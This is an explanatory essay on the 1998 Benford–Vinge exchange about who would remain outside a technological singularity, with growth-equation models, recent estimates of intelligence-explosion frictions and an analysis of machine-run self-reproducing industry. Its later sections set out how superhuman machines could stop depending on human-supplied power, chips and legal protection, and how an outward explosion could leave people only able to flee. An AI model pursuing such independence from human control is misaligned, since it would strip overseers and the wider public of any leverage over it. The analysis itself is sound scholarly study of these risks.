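# Who would remain outside a technological singularity, and what outside observers could infer

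## The 1998 exchange between Benford and Vinge

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which minds more intelligent than any human are created, and after which people find progress harder to understand than they did in the past. This form of the idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. People usually discuss the singularity as something that would happen to everyone at once. In 1998 Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objected that most of humanity would take no part. Vinge replied that those who crossed over would soon have little need of the "stay-behinds", his word for everyone else.

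The argument for a singularity is older than the term. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, with intelligent systems building better ones and leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

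Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, took up this loop and drew a harsher conclusion, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He compared the speed-up to the difference between animals and humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He knew that John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" decades earlier, but von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity.

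Vinge already considers people who remain outside the singularity in this essay. The best outcome he hopes for is that humans will become their own successors and that those who stay unaltered will be treated benignly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, and thirteen did. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each of the thirteen, and for two weeks that September anyone could continue the argument on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Benford's comment is the first of the thirteen.

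### What Benford claimed, and what Vinge disputed

The comment has fewer than two hundred words, but it contains several claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

- There is always friction. Benford writes that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In an equation, a resistive term subtracts from growth, as drag takes away from speed. He then gives it a practical meaning: nothing works perfectly, and glitches and failures of power or support will interrupt any group that is pulling away.
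- Most of humanity will not take part.
- Those who do take part may go beyond view. Benford grants this cheerfully, but only for ideas. The laws of physics still bind whoever crosses, and they will not fly faster than light.
- The rest will hardly notice. The departure of a fraction "won't affect the bulk of humanity".
- Physical power still depends on dealing with everybody else. Those who cross must secure the necessities of life and protect themselves from people who resent them. Benford expects the real change to happen at this point of contact.

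He joins the first two claims with "for", meaning that most people will not take part because friction tames every singularity, but this does not follow. A drag on growth slows everyone, including the leaders, and does not determine how many leaders there are. A drag on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone else, would leave most people behind, and diffusion can be slow even while growth at the front meets hardly any resistance. If the glitches keep interrupting the group that is pulling away, they shrink the gap and leave fewer people behind.

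The idea that humanity would barely notice also conflicts somewhat with an "outraged humanity" whose envy, Benford says, is eternal, since people cannot envy what they have not noticed. The most likely reading is that a hostile minority notices and the majority does not. The claim that little changes would then apply to most people's daily lives, and those who cross could still be in danger.

In a five-sentence reply, Vinge was curious how the resistive term would show itself. He said there may be problems nobody has guessed, and that some barriers that look immovable may be misconceptions. He agreed that nothing in his version becomes infinite. He objected only to Benford's last sentence, on physical power. He thought it plausible that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and "would not be especially ...".

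Neither Benford nor Vinge argued the point about infrastructure, so their views on it are competing conjectures. They also agreed less on the rest than it appears. Taken literally, Vinge accepted without objection the claim that the event would not affect most people. Yet in his next reply, to the novelist David Brin, he regretted that his kind of singularity does not rule out side effects such as the destruction of humanity, and his 1993 essay lists physical extinction among the possibilities. Nobody who holds that view can also expect most people to be barely aware of the event. Vinge was probably just answering a short note briefly.

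### Which singularities have an outside

Vinge could agree about infinity without giving up his own claim, because what he meant by "singularity" did not require it. Mathematicians speak of a finite-time singularity when some quantity in a model becomes infinite after a finite time, which a strong enough resistive term prevents. In a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge explained his use of the word as a place where some regularity is lost, and not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. In 1998 he had already conceded to another commenter, Peter McCluskey, that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name.

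If machine ability grew quickly and then leveled off at a thousand times the human level, the curve would have no mathematical singularity, but Vinge's thesis could still be true. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) complains that people have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they take the word in its mathematical sense. He found nine meanings of the term in the literature, including infinite progress, which hardly anyone thinks plausible.

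Vinge reduced his claim to two statements. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress. The second was that once it exists, progress will take forms that are qualitatively less understandable than past advances. Hanson had hoped for a firmer claim, but partway through the email discussion, excerpted in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he gave up on getting one and wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

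The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also among the thirteen, separated three things that people were calling by the one name. Verticality is a time at which technology develops extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics. If superintelligence arrives and progress turns vertical, but the future stays fairly predictable, has there been a singularity? Bostrom regarded this as a purely verbal question, though one worth clearing up so that people would not talk past each other. Vinge's answer went some way towards that. Verticality was to him a plausible side effect of superintelligence, while the prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted the word to convey. (His stronger claim, that post-humans would be unknowable to us, drew more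 criticism in 1998 than anything else he had written. A post-human here is any mind, human or machine in origin, well beyond unaided human ability.)

Sandberg had divided the subject differently, in a scheme that the writer Damien Broderick relayed in his comment. In the "transcension", we become more than human through augmentation or uploading (running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer). The "inflexion point" is when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, an entry on Sandberg's website, attributes a similar usage to the Extropians' FAQ, where the singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest. The last item, a "prediction horizon", is much the same as Bostrom's unpredictability.

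Not all of these leave anyone outside. The inflexion point certainly does not, because it is a date on a curve for civilisation as a whole, and everyone alive on that date passes it together. Verticality is a rate of change, which does not show whose work produces the change or who benefits. Some people may still be outside, but identifying them would require information other than the rate.

It is harder to tell whether the transcension would leave anyone outside. People could augment themselves or upload one at a time, and some could refuse, so the mechanism doesn't guarantee that everyone would be included. The phrase "We become more than human" does sound as if it covers the whole species. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most fervent of the commenters, wrote in 1998 that the singularity "happens to everyone", but he meant that it happens to every intelligent race in the cosmos.

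If the singularity is the creation of a superintelligence, everyone except that mind and others like it is outside. If it is a prediction horizon, someone must be outside, because a horizon is always relative to an observer. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer and allows for many points of entry. He thought most people had already reached that point, since they could no longer follow what was going on. Yudkowsky later classified Vinge's view on LessWrong as "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole, which also implies someone watching from a distance. Benford's phrase "beyond view" therefore adds little to this meaning of "singularity", since it describes the same horizon as seen by those who stay behind.

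In 2009, Sandberg also distinguished between a local singularity, the takeoff of a single entity or small group, and a global one, a broad evolution of the whole economy. Benford's comment makes sense only for a local singularity. A global one could affect people very unequally, but no separate fraction of them would disappear from view.

### People who cross, or machines alone

Benford describes those who cross the singularity as a "small segment" of humanity and those who remain as "the rest of us", so he is picturing people who leave other people behind. Vinge calls those who cross "critters", which could refer to any kind of being.

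In his 1993 essay, Vinge allowed that either computers or people might become superhumanly intelligent. If computers did so on their own, every human would be left behind, including the researchers who built the machines. People could become superhuman if networks "wake up" together with their users, if interfaces grow so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or if biology improves the brain. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. But he did not find it reassuring, and wrote that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite".

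In a post of 16 September 1998, he considered the most likely outcome to be a "very hard takeoff", meaning a very sudden transition, arising from finely distributed computer systems. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third.

With uploads, whether somebody has crossed the line can depend on who is looking. Vinge told the list that, in the conservative case, uploads would run faster without becoming much greater within themselves, yet "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist". The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses "outsider" for an ordinary biological human watching at ordinary speed and "insider" for a software intelligence that takes part. He doubts that anyone can stay halfway for long, because if an augmented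 brain keeps growing, the growth happens in the artificial part until the biological part is superfluous. If Hutter is right, people who set out to amplify themselves end up as software anyway, though they would have had some say in it, unlike people overtaken by machines.

If people are the ones crossing, Benford's claim that most of humanity will not take part is a forecast that could turn out false, because a cheap and safe form of amplification might spread as widely as the telephone did. If only machines cross, the claim is true of all of humanity by definition, whether or not there is friction. His claim about envy also fits the first case better, since people are more likely to envy a neighbour who has become far cleverer than they are than to envy a machine. Fear seems the likelier response to a machine, although frightened people may be just as willing as envious ones to cut off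 its power.

The claim that those left outside will hardly notice is hardest to believe when people enter the singularity, because their families and colleagues would feel their absence. Hal Finney, a programmer on the email list, expected "social shear", in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. Hanson was unconvinced. He argued that there had always been more ideas than society could use, and that the rate at which it absorbed change had long limited growth. This is a fair answer about economic growth, but it does not address the case in which part of the population stops being recognisably human.

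If the singularity involves only machines, what outsiders notice depends largely on how much matter the machines use. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter is turned into computers of fixed efficiency. During an inward explosion, people would lose track of what the machines were doing and might come to see a curious physical process instead of a society. Vinge allowed for something similar when he wrote to the physicist Michael Nielsen that we might mistake such a creation for just another force of nature. Benford's barely aware majority could live beside an inward explosion. Everyone would notice an outward explosion, which would put the machines in competition with people for resources. Hutter thinks people could probably only flee, and would soon be unable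 to do even that.

As for physical power, people who enter the singularity would begin with money, legal rights and a place in the economy, and they already deal with the rest of us every day. Machines would begin with none of these and would run on power stations and chip factories that other people own. They would therefore be more dependent at first, which makes Vinge's "soon" harder to justify.

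If people pass through the singularity, friction in the spread of the technology would be enough to make Benford right about who takes part, however fast the leaders advance. But if machines pass through it alone, only friction in the growth of their abilities could keep them from advancing beyond what outside observers can see.

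## Whether friction can stop runaway growth

Friction can keep the leaders within view only if it becomes strong enough as they advance. To see how strong, let x be the ability of whoever is pulling ahead, and suppose x grows at a rate equal to its square, dx/dt = x². Doubling x makes it grow four times as fast. If x starts at 1, it reaches 10 at time 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and becomes infinite at time 1. This is called a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. Benford thought adding a simple resistive term to the equation would always remove it.

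### How strong the resistance has to be

Suppose the resistance is 0.5x, so that dx/dt = x² − 0.5x. If x starts at 1, the resistance cancels half of the growth at first, but x still becomes infinite at time 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. As x rises, the resistance cancels a smaller share of the growth, and by the time x is 100 it cancels only half a percent. If x starts below 0.5, the resistance is larger than the growth and x shrinks towards zero. This sort of friction can therefore prevent runaway growth from starting, but can't stop growth that is already under way.

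Resistance that stays a fixed fraction of growth also fails to prevent the blow-up. Subtracting 0.5x² halves the speed throughout and moves the blow-up from time 1 to time 2. To prevent it, the resistance has to grow faster than x², though it can start out tiny. With dx/dt = x² − 0.000001x³, the resistance at the start is a millionth of the growth, and x can never pass a million, where the two terms cancel. But x still ends up about a million times larger than it began, and for most of the climb the resistance makes almost no difference. x reaches 1,000 less than a hundred-thousandth of a time unit late, and it passes half a million just after time 1.

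So Benford is literally right that a simple term can remove this singularity. But his argument also requires society's actual frictions to grow faster than whatever drives the leaders forward, and to take hold early, because a limit a million times above the starting point would not keep the leaders in view of those outside.

Benford's examples of friction are interruptions, such as glitches and failures of power or support. A single interruption only delays the blow-up. If growth in the first example stops for 0.2 units of time, the blow-up comes at 1.2. If a disaster halves x just as it reaches 10, the blow-up comes 0.1 later. Disasters would have to keep happening at ever shorter intervals to prevent the blow-up altogether.

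Michael Nielsen (1998) made a similar point in *Singularity*, replying to Benford on the email list. He wrote that interruptions may be only temporary, and asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following once they were over. He also asked what would happen if a superintelligence could get round all the resistive terms. That seems unlikely, since the speed of light presumably binds everyone, as Benford said. But growth can run away even if some resistance remains. If the leaders in the last example get better at removing friction as they advance, so that doubling x halves the coefficient of the resistance, then the resistance grows like x² instead of x³, and the blow-up returns. Nielsen concluded that Benford's main point needed more supporting evidence.

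Friction can fail to stop runaway growth in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water. The equations contain a nonlinear term, through which the flow carries its own momentum along, and a viscous force, which resists shearing and, like the 0.5x above, is linear in the speed. For decades mathematicians did not know whether viscosity always keeps a smooth flow from reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (September 2026) proved that it does not. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth outside force that takes a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time. The fluid spirals inward in a column that keeps getting thinner. Viscosity carries spin outward and never becomes negligible, but the inflow more than makes up for the loss. The total energy stays bounded because the region of extreme speed shrinks to a point.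 The proof refutes the claim that friction always prevents a singularity, but it does not refute Benford's view of society, since nobody has shown that societies behave like fluids.

### Growth that is very fast and never infinite

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) derives the condition under which ability, A, becomes infinite in a finite time, for any growth rule that depends only on the current level of A. If the rule is dA/dt = f(A), climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of these small times, which is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at that time; otherwise it never does. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f must stay positive all the way up. In the examples above, a start below 0.5 violates this requirement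 immediately, and the cubic resistance violates it when A reaches a million.

Exponential growth, where f(A) = A, does not meet the condition, because each doubling takes the same time and infinitely many doublings take forever. In the equations economists usually write, where f is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Other forms of faster-than-exponential growth do not, and Ord's example is f(A) = A log A. If A starts at about 2.7, it is about 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three, but it is finite at every date. Growth could take this form if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises in proportion to the logarithm of the group's size. Squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back.

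AI improvement comes in steps, because a system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If the generation time has a lower limit above zero, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so ability can't become infinite in that time, however large the steps are. For example, if a measure of ability starts at 2 and every generation squares it, it has more than 300 digits after ten generations but is still finite.

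A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who modelled such a process in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed in two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers then take over the work of improving them. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. In this model, computer speed becomes infinite after four years. The size of each improvement hardly matters, since Ord proves that adding the same fixed amount in every generation is enough for a singularity if the generations shorten quickly enough.

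Ord thinks it very unlikely that the loop in which AI improves AI can shorten without limit. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and the improvements soon run out. Better training methods take months to develop, and a new way of making chips can take decades. If there is such a limit, Ord considers it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while AI is shortening the loop, then exponential at machine speed, and would eventually level off. It might level off at the limits of intelligence itself, or much earlier, for example because the system lacks training data or its basic design has reached its limits.

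This is probably the best general argument on Benford's side, since it rules out infinite growth in a finite time for any process whose steps take a minimum time. Such a process could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

Some quantities can also become infinite without much happening. One of Ord's examples is the average time a system works between failures. If the system's reliability on some type of task reaches 100%, this average becomes infinite, though the system may still be unable to do many things that people can. So a singularity in a graph of AI progress might be a minor event, and growth without a singularity might still put the leaders far out of reach.

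### The frictions on AI research

Nobody has an equation for society as a whole, but economists and others have begun to estimate some of the terms for AI research, where Good's feedback loop now seems most likely to appear. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time. Diminishing returns lower the exponent in the growth equation. A shortage of computers or people can cap research effort, and slow steps set a minimum generation time. None of the four frictions subtracts from growth the way 0.5x does.

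Returns diminish because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Hanson raised this objection in 1998 to the idea of an engineer that keeps redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. Its intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time only if each redesign is equally hard. He noted that computers had made engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, because the design problems had also got harder.

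Chan and colleagues reduce this question to a comparison of two numbers, λ and β. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. A grows at the rate A^(1 − β) × E^λ, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour. Once AI does all the research, they assume that labour grows in proportion to A, since better software means more researchers, or better ones, on the same computers. Up to a constant, the growth rate is then A^(1 + λ − β). Progress keeps accelerating if the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, is above 1, because the exponent is then also above 1. If the ratio is below 1, progress fades.

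Chan and colleagues take their figures for returns from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, software quality would double in 4.5 months at first, and each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues do not expect this to happen, because they think returns will eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. They do not know how much progress is possible before then.

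These estimates are uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields begin at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so in two of them the evidence is also compatible with progress that dies away. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers roughly, by counting the names on published papers. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the progress they attribute to better software may have depended on bigger computers. If so, the true returns are lower. But most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would raise the returns. For now, it seems that AI research might well overcome the friction of diminishing returns, but nobody can rule that friction out.

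### Whether computing power sets a limit

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. Whether a growing population of automated researchers can keep accelerating with the computers it already has depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is above 1, researchers can compensate, perhaps by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of computers limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are, and they will end up waiting for more machines.

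Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the behaviour of the AI developers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected data on staff, wages, the price of computing and the amount of computing used to train models. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one firm in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If firms responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests computing can easily substitute for staff.

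The baseline model gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. The other model assumes that a useful experiment has to be reasonably close in scale to the largest current AI models, so it counts how many experiments of that size a firm can afford instead of how much computing it has. Because the largest AI models have grown so quickly, the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computing has become cheaper. The elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

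The answer therefore depends on the model. Under the baseline, an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. Under the alternative, ideas would have to become so much easier to find as software improves that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The alternative model addresses a real worry, but its data are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was one third of the computing used for training at every firm in every year, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their result could be badly wrong if it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,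 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing for research and development and final training runs took 10%. Definitions may explain part of the difference. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments to much larger models. Automated researchers might get better at this, in which case computing would hold them back less than the alternative model implies. More efficient software would not help by itself, because it reduces the computing that experiments need but increases the size of the largest models in the same proportion.

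Data could also limit growth. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems avoid this shortage by making many attempts and learning from those that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research suits this method, but progress in biology may depend on slow, expensive real-world results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration possible, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving AI but has much less effect on the wider economy. Most people might barely notice this for a while, as Benford predicted, although he did not give this reason.

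### Work that only people can do, and work that takes time

Even a small amount of work that only people can do may delay everything else. If machines write code in seconds but a person has to decide which project to pursue, the decision takes up most of the time. Economists call this the Baumol effect. It might suggest that an explosion has to wait until AI can do every part of the research.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that friction does not necessarily prevent runaway growth. In its model, the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if two conditions are met. That share must shrink fast enough, and AI must get more done with the same computers on the tasks it has already taken over. Without those efficiency gains, automation just spreads the computers over more tasks. Rapid progress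 on one condition cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli used tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2023 this task length doubled about every 131 days. Given the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling removes about 60% of the work that only people could still do. Tadepalli then excluded the part of the trend that came from larger computers and got a return of 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. The corresponding figure for efficiency is just 1.07.

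Both figures are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran simulations that varied all the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect how far the published evidence disagrees. The simulations are more useful for comparing the two conditions, and efficiency was the weaker one 80% of the time. The work that only people can do therefore seems to be the smaller obstacle, as long as the tasks in METR's tests resemble the rest of AI research. If the remaining human work is mostly judgement that no test captures, its share may be shrinking more slowly than the tests suggest.

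Less evidence exists about slow steps than about other kinds of friction. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by making the training more efficient. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time these methods can save. If three months were the shortest possible generation time, a singularity would be impossible by Ord's argument. But AI would still improve ten-thousandfold in a year if each generation were ten times better than the last.

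Most of these estimates include one friction and leave out others. Chan and colleagues ignore limits on computing when they calculate the 17 months, and Tadepalli's model omits experiments that need computers. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the whole loop instead. They use an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI and calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

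They put the actual figure at around 9% or less. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, when the best models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That works out at 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were very likely overestimating. By this rough calculation, frictions were still preventing runaway growth in September 2026. However, the gain from each point was probably rising, and Chan and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow.

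Some frictions come from people who object to the process. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This resembles the failures of "support" that Benford had in mind. Such opposition can restrict the supply of computers, which would matter a great deal if research needs more of them, but much less otherwise.

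### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More, a philosopher and one of Hanson's thirteen commenters, expected friction to smooth progress out without stopping it, producing "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that AI would reach the human level, but he saw no reason why superintelligence should follow immediately, because minds that only think faster still have to wait for experiments and still need better ideas about intelligence. Great improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. He also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world overnight, because it would need money and the cooperation of slower organisations, and the "viscosity" of the rest of the world would limit physical change.

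How much more thought would help depends largely on the number of minds. A few very fast minds of human ability would make little difference, but millions working together would bring rapid improvements. The larger number now looks realistic. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI systems could do research at the level of human experts for what today's systems cost to run, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day, and an AI system uses about half a million on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That would be enough for the work of 20 million researchers, an estimate that Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

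Recent models contain something similar to More's surge. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at some parts of AI research than at others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that need equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing for that process to zero, the total falls only by half, and it stays there until somebody improves the other process. Such a growth spurt is temporary, whereas More meant a lasting increase in the pace of change. Ord's sequence is closer to More's idea, because growth continues at a much higher rate for some time before it levels off.

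More's prediction is easier to defend than Benford's claim because it does not require friction strong enough to stop growth. But it offers Benford little support, since Vinge's thesis does not require a vertical growth curve. Ten years of progress every year would count as a surge, and the leaders could still soon be beyond everyone else's understanding.

### Who the friction leaves behind

Even if friction prevents a singularity, most people might still take part in what happens instead. Suppose two groups both grow at the rate x², one starting at 1 and the other at 0.9. Without friction, the first group becomes infinite at time 1, when the second has only reached 9, so a small head start becomes an infinite gap. With the tiny cubic resistance from before, the first group levels off near a million soon after time 1, and the second catches up soon after time 1.11.

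Leaving people out requires a different kind of friction. With a resistance of 0.5x, a group that starts at 1 still reaches a singularity, while a group that starts at 0.4 dwindles to nothing. Benford needs both the friction that holds back beginners and the friction that holds back the most advanced. With both terms in the equation, the first group levels off near a million and the second still dwindles. He would also have to explain why the second group can't buy or copy what the first has made, which these equations leave out.

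Nielsen noticed this gap in 1998 and found it the most useful part of Benford's comment. He wrote that the timescale for an individual who crosses differs from the timescale for larger groups, and that the two need separate arguments. To show that most of humanity will not take part, Benford would need a reason why friction should delay everyone else longer than it delays the leaders.

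## Whether those who cross still need those who stay

However clever the leaders become, their computers need electricity that somebody has to supply. Benford expected the leaders to keep depending on everyone else for such things, but Vinge did not. Others have since worked out how machines could become independent and roughly how long it might take.

### What the machines need, and who supplies it

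Suppose those who cross are minds running on computers, which is where Hutter expected even augmented people to end up. They would need at least these things:

- Electricity. Power companies generate it, and crews keep the grid working.
- Chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, alongside the United States, as likely participants in an explosion that depends on better chips, because of their place in the supply chain.
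- Repair. Technicians replace failed parts and keep the cooling running.
- Materials and transport. Miners, refiners, sailors and drivers get copper, silicon and spare parts to where builders want them.
- Legal protection. Governments recognise ownership, grant permits and send the police when somebody attacks a site.

Most of the people Benford called "the rest of us" supply nothing on this list directly. A few countries could cut off the supply of advanced chips, and a few thousand engineers could probably black out a large data centre, but a schoolteacher or a subsistence farmer could do neither. Those who cross may therefore need some of the people outside without depending on humanity as a whole, and the bargaining power belongs to whoever controls something hard to replace.

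### An industry that can reproduce itself

To be independent of people, the machines would need an industry that can produce everything it uses, including more robots, chips, power stations and mines. Robots that can repair a data centre would not be enough if people still had to make the robots.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an industry could grow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder argues that AGI could also do physical work, because an AI able to do every remote job could operate robots remotely. Machines under human control have handled radioactive material since the 1940s, so the missing part was mostly an AI to control them. The robots should also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours,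 or about six weeks.

The estimate uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. Making aluminium takes electricity, ore and machinery, and making the machinery takes aluminium. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such industries can grow together if they reinvest what they produce. Binder applied this method to 402 industries, using 2017 data and adding the robots and chips that would replace the workers. By this estimate, physical output could double roughly every year. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, it would still double in well under two years.

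The American economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. An economy that can manufacture its workers does not have this problem, and could double every 20 months even if it spent half its output on other things.

Binder assumes no new technology, which probably makes the growth estimate too low, since American factories in 2017 suited human workers. But the calculation ignores the rising cost of extracting raw materials. Binder thinks this matters little, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil would run short, and an economy that didn't burn fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, a LessWrong essay about the same process, objected that a factory running on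 solar panels can't double as quickly as the essay assumes, because of the energy it takes to build a new one. That energy requirement would set a minimum doubling time, like Ord's minimum generation time, but it would not stop growth.

The yearly doubling applies to an industry that already has the right machines, and today's economy has few of them. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double after AGI arrives, and electricity generation takes about four. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Investors would compete for machinery and builders during this period, so factories might well employ more people. Those who cross could therefore need outsiders more than before for some years.

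Vinge expected faster construction because he thought infrastructure would become "instant" or "throw-away". In his 1998 reply to Sandberg, he predicted that this new infrastructure would be so much better and easier to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder similarly says that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a rapidly growing economy. A bridge that lasts a century uses steel that could have gone into machines, and those machines could have doubled in number many times before the bridge wore out.

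Robots are still a long way from running an industry by themselves. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. One robotic system already fits memory cards into servers at a factory in Shanghai. But Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that most humanoids in factories are on trial and still need people. The best-known trial lasted eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a robot placed metal parts in welding fixtures and helped build more than 30,000 cars. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that this year's units are staying inside the company for testing and that reliability is still a central obstacle.

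Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of humanoid robots in the first half of the year. Leading American AI developers that wanted robots now would therefore have to buy most of them abroad. Forethought likewise expects an explosion that includes all of industry to involve China and the Gulf states more, and to spread power more widely, than one confined to software.

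Benford is clearly right about the present. Vinge's "soon" is plausible if it means years, or a decade or two, after AI can do all human work. A timescale of weeks is hard to defend, though it would be easier to defend if new technology let machines build themselves much faster, a possibility Binder's calculation leaves out.

### What trade can protect

Perhaps those who cross would keep trading with those who stay even after they could manage alone, because trade would make both sides better off. Under the principle of comparative advantage, each side gains by specializing in what it gives up least to produce, even if the other side is better at producing everything.

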